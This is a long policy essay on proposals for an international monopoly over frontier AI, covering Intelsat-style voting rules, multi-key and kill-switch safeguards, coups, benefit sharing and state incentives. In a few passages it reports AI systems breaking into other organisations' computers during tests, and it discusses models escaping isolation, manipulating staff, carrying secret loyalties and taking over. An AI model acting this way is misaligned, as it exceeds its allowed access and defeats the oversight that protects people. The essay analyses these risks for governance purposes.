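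Scher and colleagues doubt that AI will also speed up safety research enough for a short pause to be sufficient, as some people hope. Early systems may not be good enough to solve the hardest alignment problems, and building better ones brings the danger closer. People would also have to trust the systems' work, or find a way to get useful research from systems they didn't trust. Scher and colleagues say no company has published a detailed plan for this, though they accept that it might work if developers were much more cautious than they are now.

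A monopoly could give safety research more resources than competing companies do. In one week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used by AI-led work. Computing power is a poor measure of effort, since some safety research depends more on people. Still, a developer with no rivals could raise that share without worrying about falling behind. But if all its automated researchers were copies of one model, the added research would not be very varied, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

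Automated research would also weaken a monopoly based on hiring. Even if a body had spent years recruiting the world's best scientists, an outsider could get a capable model and run thousands of copies. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that models were not yet obviously capable enough for this to matter. That judgement looks much less reliable if Anthropic's figures are roughly right.

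People still supervise AI research, so interviews and employment rules would have some effect. As AI takes over more of the research, the body would have to prevent others from obtaining models capable of doing it and monitor the chips that could run them. Open-weight models make the first task harder because they are close behind the best closed models. Once a model that could do useful AI research was available to download, the body could restrict that research only by controlling the chips.

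## Who controls the monopoly holder

The case for an international monopoly depends on the monopoly being less dangerous than the race it would replace. In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill expects the Intelsat project to restrain any single country better than an American government project would, but to concentrate power more than regulated private companies would. He thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate but less feasible, and would have to concede more to authoritarian governments.

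He has since become more hesitant. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, he gives more weight than before to the possibility that automated AI research will speed up progress only moderately, and to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems do what people intend. Either would make the race less dangerous, leaving less reason to accept the dangers of a monopoly.

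### What could go wrong with each monopoly

A member state could take control of the body, or the body's leaders and staff could use it to seize power. The body could also make a bad decision that no rival would correct, or lose control of its AI systems. The table gives rough judgements of how much each monopoly would add to these dangers.

| Monopoly over | Capture by one state | Seizure of power by insiders | Uncorrected mistakes | Escape of AI systems |
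|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Very serious, since the state could cut off any AI user | Serious, though insiders would still need a capable model | Bad rationing would harm every service that uses AI | Little added danger unless the body also trains models |
| Frontier models | Very serious, since the state would gain abilities nobody else had | The most serious of the four | Users could not switch to a safer model | The most serious of the four |
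| Training data | Limited, since outsiders would keep their chips and old copies | Slight, apart from theft of dangerous data | Slower progress in medicine and science | Almost none |
| Frontier research | Serious, since the state would get the best methods first | Serious, since few outsiders would know what insiders could do | The most serious of the four, since outsiders could not see the errors | Outsiders would know less about how to respond |

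A state that took control of a compute monopoly could threaten a hospital, a bank and a rival army in the same way, even if none of them trained models. Sastry and colleagues observe that control over computing is fairly widely spread today, and that providers do not seem to use their position for political ends. They warn that if governments gain more control, companies and other powerful groups may try to use it for their own purposes.

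Users would notice being cut off, but a body with the only frontier model could act in secret, for example by using the model to find weaknesses in other countries' computer networks. A data monopoly would give its holder far less power over others. A country denied a dataset would still have its chips, its researchers and the text it had already collected, so it could often ignore a threat to withhold data.

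### Who would win a vote

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, rather than for war or science. Its plan relies partly on voting rules to prevent capture. Members would have votes in proportion to their equity, like shareholders in a company.

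| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Apparently yes |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include which company to hire, what limits to put on the AI's goals, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether to change the treaty.

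If countries bought all of the remaining 23%, major decisions would work like this:

| Group acting together | Share of votes | Could it pass a major decision? | Could it block one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | No | Yes |
| All nine founders | 67% | Yes, by a third of a percentage point | Yes |
| Any four founders without the United States | At most 15% | No | Yes, under the founders' rule |
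| Every country except the United States | 48% | No | Yes |
| Every country that is not a founder | 33% | No | No, by a third of a percentage point |

The founders' rule therefore gives America's allies a check on major decisions, although they would own very little of the project. The rest of the world could not stop the founders even by voting together.

If companies buy the 23%, only 77 percentage points of equity will have votes, because companies do not get votes. The United States would hold 52 of those points, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds, so only the founders' rule would stop it from making major decisions alone. It would reach two-thirds once buyers without votes held 22 points, so other countries could keep it below that threshold by buying slightly more than one of the 23 points between them.

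The same problem could arise on the first day, because the project would sell the 23% in stages and unsold shares can't be voted. Counting unsold and voteless shares in the total would fix this by keeping the United States at 52%.

The draft treaty in the plan's appendix leaves out the founders' rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If it took effect in that form and companies bought the 23%, the United States could amend the treaty alone. The draft also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, which suggests that countries in good standing might have no votes unless they joined. In that case, the American share of the votes would rise to 52 out of 67, or 78%.

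Forethought expects a coalition of democracies to resist authoritarian rule because each member would fear losing power to the others. MacAskill adds that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want that than a leader picked at random. But the median leader would have little influence if the United States held 52% of the votes, because most decisions would then depend on whoever governed it.

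Small countries would have almost no influence. The plan would divide half of the 10% equity share equally among countries in good standing and the other half by population, so a country of 10 million people would get about 0.03% of the total equity. Even India would get only about 1%, roughly the share a country must exceed to sit on the board of governors.

Emery-Xu and colleagues note that international institutions often reflect the balance of power when states create them, and lose support as that balance shifts. Partly for this reason, the Intelsat treaty would be temporary, and members would replace it within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. They might therefore have to negotiate the permanent rules just after AGI had made one of them much stronger.

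### Stopping a host government

A government that lost a vote could still send soldiers to the data centres on its territory. The proposed safeguards are meant to make those data centres less useful to that government.

One idea is to make training runs need keys from several states, much as two people must often act together to arm a nuclear weapon. Sastry and colleagues describe how this could work:

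1. The developer tells the key holders what it plans to train.
2. Each holder that approves adds a cryptographic signature to the job.
3. The chips check the signatures and refuse to start if any is missing.

Requiring joint signatures before chips can train a model would stop one state, or a few employees, from training one secretly. Cryptographers already have methods for joint signatures, but someone would have to modify the chips and their software to enforce them. Scher and colleagues expect this to take years if the chips must resist a capable government. A host government with control of the site could try to remove the check, or use ordinary chips instead. Signatures for training also would not control the use of a finished model unless the chips required signatures to run it.

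The key holders would need to know enough about each training run to judge it, which could expose secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest research on zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a claim about a run is true without revealing the details. They also warn that every holder would gain a veto over useful work. A state could refuse to approve training a medical model until it got a concession on something else.

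Keys may still work better under a monopoly than under an agreement that leaves the computers with states. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's computers than to their own.

Under the Intelsat plan's scheme for encrypting and dividing the weights, any six of the nine founders could unlock them. Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method that hides a number, such as an encryption key, in a curve. In the simplest case, the curve is a straight line, and the secret is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. Each person gets one point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line. To require six people, the method uses a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine.

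The mathematics is well established and would protect a stored copy against a thief or a single disloyal founder. But a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, at least inside its chips, so soldiers who arrived while the model was running might be able to extract it. The division would also let any four founders make the stored weights useless, because the other five could not unlock them.

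**Kill switches** are meant for use if the United States seizes the data centres after the project has built AGI. Leaders of every founding country would have access to them. Forethought admits that the United States might refuse this arrangement, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. A host government would then gain fewer chips from a seizure, but it could keep using those it owned.

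A switch that works from another country needs a connection to the site, which creates security risks. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, studies a project run by the American government and recommends disconnecting its data centres from outside networks. That rules out a remote switch, so even the president would have to give the order through a designated person in the project. A host government could arrest that person. If the site were connected, the host government could cut the cable. Sastry and colleagues also warn that criminals or a misaligned AI system might use the switch to disable computers for their own purposes.

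Chips that need regular permission to keep working would avoid some of these problems. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that stop or slow down when a digital licence expires. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses the RAND Corporation's version of this idea, "offline licensing". RAND concluded that such mechanisms were possible but might take several years to develop and deploy. If the founders renewed the licences every week, seized chips would stop within a week even if nobody outside could reach them. The host would have that week, plus any time it had spent preparing, to get around the licence.

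Spreading the data centres across countries needs no new technology, but the Intelsat plan would leave half of the computing power in the United States. The other founders would still have most of the total if Germany seized the machines on its territory. But if the United States seized its half, it would have as much as the other eight founders combined, plus any chips that American companies had kept for other work.

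Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest the cruder safeguard of placing the body's computers where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons, so that anyone who seized the site would expect to lose it. They compare this with Taiwan, whose chip factories are highly vulnerable to the leading powers. A treaty could also forbid members to hide large data centres, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to conceal their activities from each other's monitoring.

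The weapons for such a strike already exist, but the host could defend the site or copy the model weights elsewhere before the missiles arrived. The strike might then destroy the chips but not the weights, which are the most dangerous part. Small countries could not threaten a strike, while major powers could do so too easily, perhaps in a dispute unrelated to AI. Carrying out the threat might start a war.

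A host government that prepared for months could probably defeat any of the electronic safeguards. The safeguards would work better against a sudden seizure or a few disloyal employees, because they would give the other members time to respond. Against a determined host, the members would ultimately have to rely on having machines elsewhere or being willing to attack.

### Insiders with the only capable AI

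In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a very small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government, and they may refuse. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could remove this check in three ways:

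- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them.
- An AI project's leaders could give its systems secret loyalties that are hard for others to detect.
- A few people could get exclusive access to AI that is far better than human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or attacking computers.

A monopoly over frontier models would create exclusive access by design. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single project could secretly control all of those systems. If only one body may build the best models, governments cannot follow this advice without accepting weaker models.

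The body could still follow their other recommendations by banning certain uses, auditing its models for secret loyalties and giving several governments access to its best systems. The draft Intelsat treaty includes the related idea that the AI should not be loyal to any one country or person. Auditors from different countries would have to check for such loyalties separately, since a single team might include the people who planted one.

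A coup could also lead to an AI takeover. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and could not easily have others supervise it at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters would have made it much easier for the AI to take over.

### Accidents at a single developer

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Both companies had plenty of money, skilled staff and strong reasons to prevent such incidents. Competition may have left them less time for checks, but an AI system can get out of a badly isolated test even without that pressure, so an international body with no competitors would still need protection against accidents.

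A monopoly would at least reduce the number of developers that could cause an accident. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous system in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or just under 10%. Replacing them with a single developer would make a loss of control less likely as long as that developer's own chance stayed below this figure. But its models might be more capable than those the companies would have built, so a failure might do more harm.

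Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a single national project. She takes no position on whether the government should create such a project, and she does not examine the wider danger of concentrated power.

| Safety feature | What the project would do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Report test results at regular intervals, after set increases in computing, and whenever a model shows a listed ability |
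| Pause protocols | Let staff stop a training run, and set levels of risk at which work must stop |
| Board oversight | Give technical experts legal power to refuse a new training run or a new use of a model |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team examine the project's safety work and another estimate the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and prepare for crises, including stolen weights and an internal coup |
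| Verification project | Develop ways to check compliance with future international limits |
| Automated research plan | Limit how much authority AI researchers get and how far they may speed up the work |

The pause rules are modeled on Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. In an AI project, a junior researcher who saw signs of danger would contact a designated colleague, who would stop the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The researcher might have to explain the decision to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

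The board would decide whether to resume. It would also vote before and after the main training run, before staff began to use the model, and before the model got access to more systems. Each time, developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause.

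Automated research would make supervision even harder. If AI made development 30 times as fast, people might need to do at least 30 times as much reviewing to keep up. The project would therefore set a firm limit on the speed-up. Even a monopoly would face pressure to raise that limit if a country outside the agreement was catching up.

Bad information about rivals can also create pressure to go faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. The project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes keeping the people who assess rivals separate from the people who build AI, because the builders might exaggerate a threat to justify going faster.

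Many of these features rely on institutions that an international body would not have. Congress would give the board its legal power, and the president could order a halt. Inspectors general, the officials who audit American government agencies, can demand records and must report to Congress. The founders of an international project would have to create a court or assembly with similar powers. If the United States used its 52% to choose the board and the auditors, they might prevent accidents but do little to prevent capture.

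### Sharing the benefits

Most countries would have little say in the Intelsat project, and MacAskill calls its founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". Emery-Xu and colleagues expect poorer countries to hesitate to trust developed ones with so much power. A body that forbids others to build frontier AI therefore has to offer them something in return if they are to accept its authority as legitimate.

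*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that leading countries could share: the resources for developing AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; and the money that AI earns. The Intelsat plan mainly offers the last two, and also promises countries in good standing a fair share of newly valuable resources.

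Access to AI may not help people who cannot afford to use it. Dennis and colleagues calculate that moderate use of one leading model cost about $18 a month at the time, or 9% of monthly income per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. But prices were falling quickly, and open-weight models were already available in most of the world. About a third of the world's people also lacked reliable internet access, so some countries would need basic infrastructure first.

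Money is more flexible, but rich countries have a poor record of sharing it. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. A fund that owned shares in AI companies and paid out the dividends would depend less on donors' annual decisions. Its payouts would also grow with the industry, so they would be larger if AI caused more economic disruption.

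Sharing can make a monopoly more powerful as well as more acceptable. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country could come to rely on foreign AI for its public services, then be threatened with losing access unless it changed an unrelated policy. Leading countries could also restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread, then offer partial access as a favour.

The Intelsat plan is open to this kind of abuse because whether a country is in good standing is a major decision, which the founders could make without any other country's support. Under the draft treaty, the United States could make it alone if companies had bought the 23%. A country might obey every rule and still lose its income, its access to models and its AI-related trade after a vote it had almost no power to influence.

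The form of a benefit affects how easily the body can take it away. The body can withdraw access to a model within minutes, but it cannot take back money it has already paid or a drug formula it has published. Chips in the recipient country would also be hard to recover, but they could help that country train a forbidden model. The monopoly would therefore be more legitimate if it shared benefits mainly through published discoveries and a fund whose payments it could not stop, and if an independent court decided which countries had broken the rules.

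## Whether states would agree

A share of the benefits might persuade some governments to accept an international monopoly, but each would compare what it received with what it gave up. The result would depend on which resource the monopoly covered and how far ahead the country already was.

### What each government would give up

| Monopoly over | United States | China | States that make chips or chip-making equipment | States with little AI industry |
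|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Most of the world's AI chips | A smaller stock, and its own chip industry | The freedom to choose their customers | Little now, but the right to build later |
| Frontier models | Its lead, and its army's own frontier models | Its chance to catch up, and its army's own frontier models | Little, unless they have leading developers | The right to train such models later |
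| Frontier research | Its companies' secret methods | The search for methods that need fewer chips | Possibly some research on better chips | Some university research |
| Narrow data controls | Open publication of a few kinds of data | The same | The same | The same, plus some control over samples they supply |

A compute monopoly would take the most from the United States, which has about 72% of the world's AI compute on its territory and would hand over roughly seven times as much as China. China would also lose its chip industry, which it values as protection against American export controls.

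A model monopoly would leave most chips where they are, but it would stop armies from building their own frontier models. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why inspecting AI is so sensitive. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's other weapons, but someone who examines an AI system closely may learn about the country's whole army and its main industries, because both use the same technology. Under a monopoly, an army would have no frontier models to inspect. But its officers would have to use weaker models or send their plans to machines that their rivals helped to run.

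Narrow data controls would require states to give up the least. Under Bloomfield's proposal for grading pathogen data, almost all biological data would stay open, and few governments depend on publishing the rest. Governments might accept such controls partly because they would do very little to slow a race for better general-purpose AI.

Chatham House thinks that the United States and China would currently refuse even enforceable limits. The United States has no incentive to restrict its AI industry by treaty when it could do so at home, and it prefers not to restrict it at all. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its model weights and training methods. A monopoly over models or computing power would require more from both countries than such limits would.

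### Bargaining over a lead

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to either of two countries, and racing carries a 10% chance of a disaster in which both get nothing. If they are equally likely to win, each can expect 45 from racing. A safe joint project that gave each 50 would be better for both.

Now suppose one country has an 80% chance of winning. Racing would give it an expected 72 and its rival 18, so it would reject an equal split. Both would still gain from a split of 76 to 24, but the weaker country would have to trust the leader not to take everything once the project succeeded. An agreement is therefore easier while nobody knows who will win, because neither country needs to be promised special treatment.

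In her chapter of the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty also has dangers, because countries are more likely to misjudge each other during a long period when nobody knows what a rival's AI can do. She suggests that faster and more open progress might be safer, though a fast race would leave less time to negotiate.

Whether governments would agree also depends on how important they expect AI to be. In his plan for an Intelsat-style project, MacAskill writes that American leaders will mainly want partners to share the cost if they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but will make much bigger concessions for an agreement if they expect AI to start improving itself explosively. He thinks the first view is more likely to prevail, but that a project is more likely under the second. However, leaders may adopt the second view only when one country is already clearly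 ahead, and that country would then have the least reason to share.

Countries in the chip supply chain have some power to influence whether the United States would agree. MacAskill suggests that other democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington. They could offer money, researchers and guaranteed priority access to chips. They could also threaten to withhold processors or lithography machines, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects.

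Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge is more doubtful about such threats in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence against China, and Britain and France would struggle to replace that protection. MacAskill answers that the threats may not need to be very credible, because his plan would require little of the United States, which would keep control of most decisions. This makes American agreement more likely, but it gives up much of the international control that a monopoly is supposed to provide.

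Countries with little AI industry can make fewer threats, and a coalition could offer them chips, access to models or equity. Chatham House finds that many of them already care more about getting AI infrastructure, data and computing power than about regulating AI. Belfield compares the possible bargain to biodiversity agreements, in which poorer countries supply genetic resources and get a share of the benefits. In an AI bargain, these countries might supply data or agree to prevent misuse on their territory.

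### Chips as a reward for compliance

Belfield proposes four institutions that governments could build one after another:

1. **Domestic regulation.** A company planning a very large training run would assess the risks beforehand, protect the model from theft, report how it used its data centres and submit to independent tests.
2. **An International AI Agency.** It would bring national rules into line and check that countries enforced them, as the IAEA does for nuclear safeguards.
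3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.
4. **An allied public-private partnership.** The United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together.

The agreement would reward compliance with access to chips. A company that refused oversight could not collect enough chips for a frontier training run, and a country that refused it could not import them. Countries could not avoid oversight by stockpiling chips, because they need each new generation to stay competitive. A country that started to comply could regain access, so Belfield sees the agreement as less hostile to China than export controls that offer no way to regain it.

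Only a few governments would need to take part at first. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in the supply chain. Many of those steps have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of equipment covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports. Belfield thinks a chip register could start with reports from six companies.

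The first three institutions would combine verified limits with a non-proliferation regime rather than create a monopoly, since companies in compliant countries would keep their chips and train their own models. Belfield expects countries outside the supply chain to resent this division, as some resent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, buy many chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI when he wrote in 2024.

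Two later developments weaken the reward. Belfield relied on assessments that smuggling was small, but Epoch AI has since estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also notes that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls and now lets Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A country has less reason to accept inspectors if it can buy good chips without doing so.

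### From an allied project to a monopoly

Belfield's fourth institution could become a monopoly gradually. The partnership would begin with one cluster and one frontier model, and members would expand it if the pilot went well. Chipmakers could then sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually to nobody else, so no government would have to ban private training. Companies could still build smaller models, use the partnership's models or buy its chips after it had moved on to the next generation.

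He compares the arrangement with the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies share costs and get different levels of access. He admits that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending.

Belfield ranks allied, national and private projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resisting misuse. It comes second to the national project for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

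The ranking for misuse looks generous. Belfield expects Washington to make the main decisions, informing or consulting its allies but giving them no formal vote. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Allies could complain or leave, but they might be unable to take any models or chips with them. Even after chipmakers stopped selling to anyone else, the arrangement would be closer to an American monopoly with partners than to control by an international body.

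A global project would include China and, ideally, every country able to build frontier AI. It would have more legitimacy and would leave no powerful rival outside. But Belfield calls a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. Rival countries work together on particle accelerators and the International Space Station because those projects have few military uses, whereas frontier AI has many, and each side would fear that the other had joined to steal the technology. MacAskill adds that disputes in the Security Council could paralyse a project led by the United Nations.

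### Leaving China out

Founding members might leave China out because the United States would probably refuse to join otherwise. MacAskill assumes this in his plan, although he would encourage China to join afterwards. A smaller group of friendly countries could agree faster and share secrets more safely. It could also gain a large enough lead to slow down for safety tests.

A partnership that excluded China might worry Beijing less than an American project would. Belfield argues that Washington would find it hard to plan a surprise attack with AI if it first had to persuade allies and companies to take part. The partnership would also need internal reports on the timing and size of its training runs, and could show some of them to China. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller makes a similar suggestion, provided China believes the allies can restrain the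 United States. China would be hard to convince of this if the allies had no votes.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race with China would be more dangerous than supporters of the race expect. The United States might lose. Fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage could lead to war, especially over Taiwan. Developers in a hurry could also lose control of a superintelligent system, in which case no country would win.

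Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence yet. They see little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race, and they cite research that attributes the claim of a race almost entirely to people connected with the United States. If American leaders act on that claim, China may decide it has to race.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it mostly concerns what China says and does in public, and a secret military programme would leave few public signs. But the argument does not depend on knowing China's present aims, because a coalition that banned outside training and cut off AI-related trade would give even a cautious Chinese government a reason to build its own frontier models.

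If China were invited later instead of included from the start, it would have to accept rules written by others, and the coalition would already have built up its lead. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1946, when the American plan would have required it to admit foreign geologists while the United States kept its bombs. MacAskill's plan also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to attract China, but the founders would then rely on TSMC's factories there.

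Cooperation on safety requires less from states than either kind of project. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it was safer if both sides had them. For the same reason, countries could share methods for keeping AI under control. This would help even if they never agreed on who should build the systems, although some methods might also make a rival's models more capable.

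### A competitor instead of a monopoly

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, whose contributors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes that medium-sized "bridge powers" build a frontier developer of their own, without the United States or China. The plan would not require anyone to stop training models, and if it succeeded, it would add another competitor.

The Blueprint compares this partnership with three alternatives:

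| Choice | Distance from the frontier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Several months | The supplier or its government can end access |
| Use open-weight models | More than six months | Developers may stop publishing their best models |
| Support a national company | Behind | Each country pays for its own infrastructure |
| Join the partnership | Competitive, if it succeeds | Members must agree on money and priorities |

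The contributors prefer the partnership because they think the other choices leave a country either dependent on foreign AI or weaker than countries that use it freely. A member would have a guaranteed right to use the partnership's models and more influence over international rules, since the United States and China would have to negotiate with a group that could build such models itself.

The case against open-weight models has become less clear. By late 2026, estimates put them about two to seven months behind, so a country could save a lot of money by waiting. But the best of these models were Chinese, and the leading American one was almost six months behind, which might not reassure a government worried about dependence.

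The Blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. It extrapolates these figures from past trends and warns that they are unreliable. Anthropic's chief executive had predicted training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, but the Blueprint projects $1.1 billion for that year.

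The European Union has committed more than €20 billion to computing sites that the partnership could use. That is roughly the projected price of one leading cluster in 2028, but a developer also has to pay for experiments, failed runs and the next generation of chips. The five largest planned European sites would have at least 500,000 AI chips in total. If those chips matched H100s, they could do in about a month what 40,000 of them would do in a year, but they would amount to only 3% of the world's current AI compute. The plan could therefore plausibly produce a frontier model, but keeping up with the frontier would be much harder.

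The Blueprint proposes that members spend selectively. They would pool expert-labelled data, look for better methods instead of matching American spending, and concentrate on reliable systems for customers such as governments and hospitals. They would also try to bring researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from, or now work in, a country other than the United States or China. This count includes people who left home long ago and may not want to return.

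The partnership would still buy its processors mainly from American companies, so the US government could stop it by blocking the sales. Its members might threaten to withhold Dutch lithography machines or Korean memory in return. Belfield and MacAskill both see such a project as a bargaining tool that could persuade the United States to include its allies in a joint project. The Blueprint's partnership could therefore help create a monopoly, even though it was designed to work without one. Until then, it would be another developer that anyone building a monopoly would have to persuade to join or else exclude.

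| | Belfield's allied project | Global project | Blueprint partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States, its allies and companies | All leading AI countries, including China | Medium-sized countries |
| Who decides | Mainly the United States | The members | Appointed managers, under the members' supervision |
| Strong rivals outside | China | None, if every country complies | The United States and China |
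| Hardest requirement | American willingness to share | Trust between rivals | Enough money and American chips |

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The United States and China, the two leading powers, reached their most important official agreement on AI in September 2026, after weeks of calls from technology executives and politicians for stricter rules. They agreed to hold a dialogue and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' versions. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it AI. The White House expected the next exchange by November, and China in November.

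On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what the United States hoped to discuss at Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, but warned that their interests would not always align. At the September summit, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

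Neither the dialogue nor the channel transfers control of any chips, models, data or research to an international body. A warning about an escaped AI system could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would leave the system's owner in charge.

The United Nations has not taken control of these resources either. It has created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which can inform governments and bring them together. Chatham House points out that the UN generally cannot override its members on technology and that its search for consensus tends to produce weak agreements. The UN also lacks the speed and technical staff to keep up with developers.

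The American-led coalition Pax Silica has more direct influence over supply chains. Its members cooperate to secure supplies and gain economic advantage, so they might one day have the means and the motive to create something like Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. For now, the governments and companies involved keep their own chips and factories.

Chatham House expects that serious international control of AI may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse for states than cooperating. MacAskill drafted his treaty for a similar moment, when an event has suddenly changed political opinion. AI systems broke into several organisations in 2026, but opinion in Washington and Beijing did not change in this way. The two governments agreed to warn each other about such incidents but not to give up the systems that cause them.
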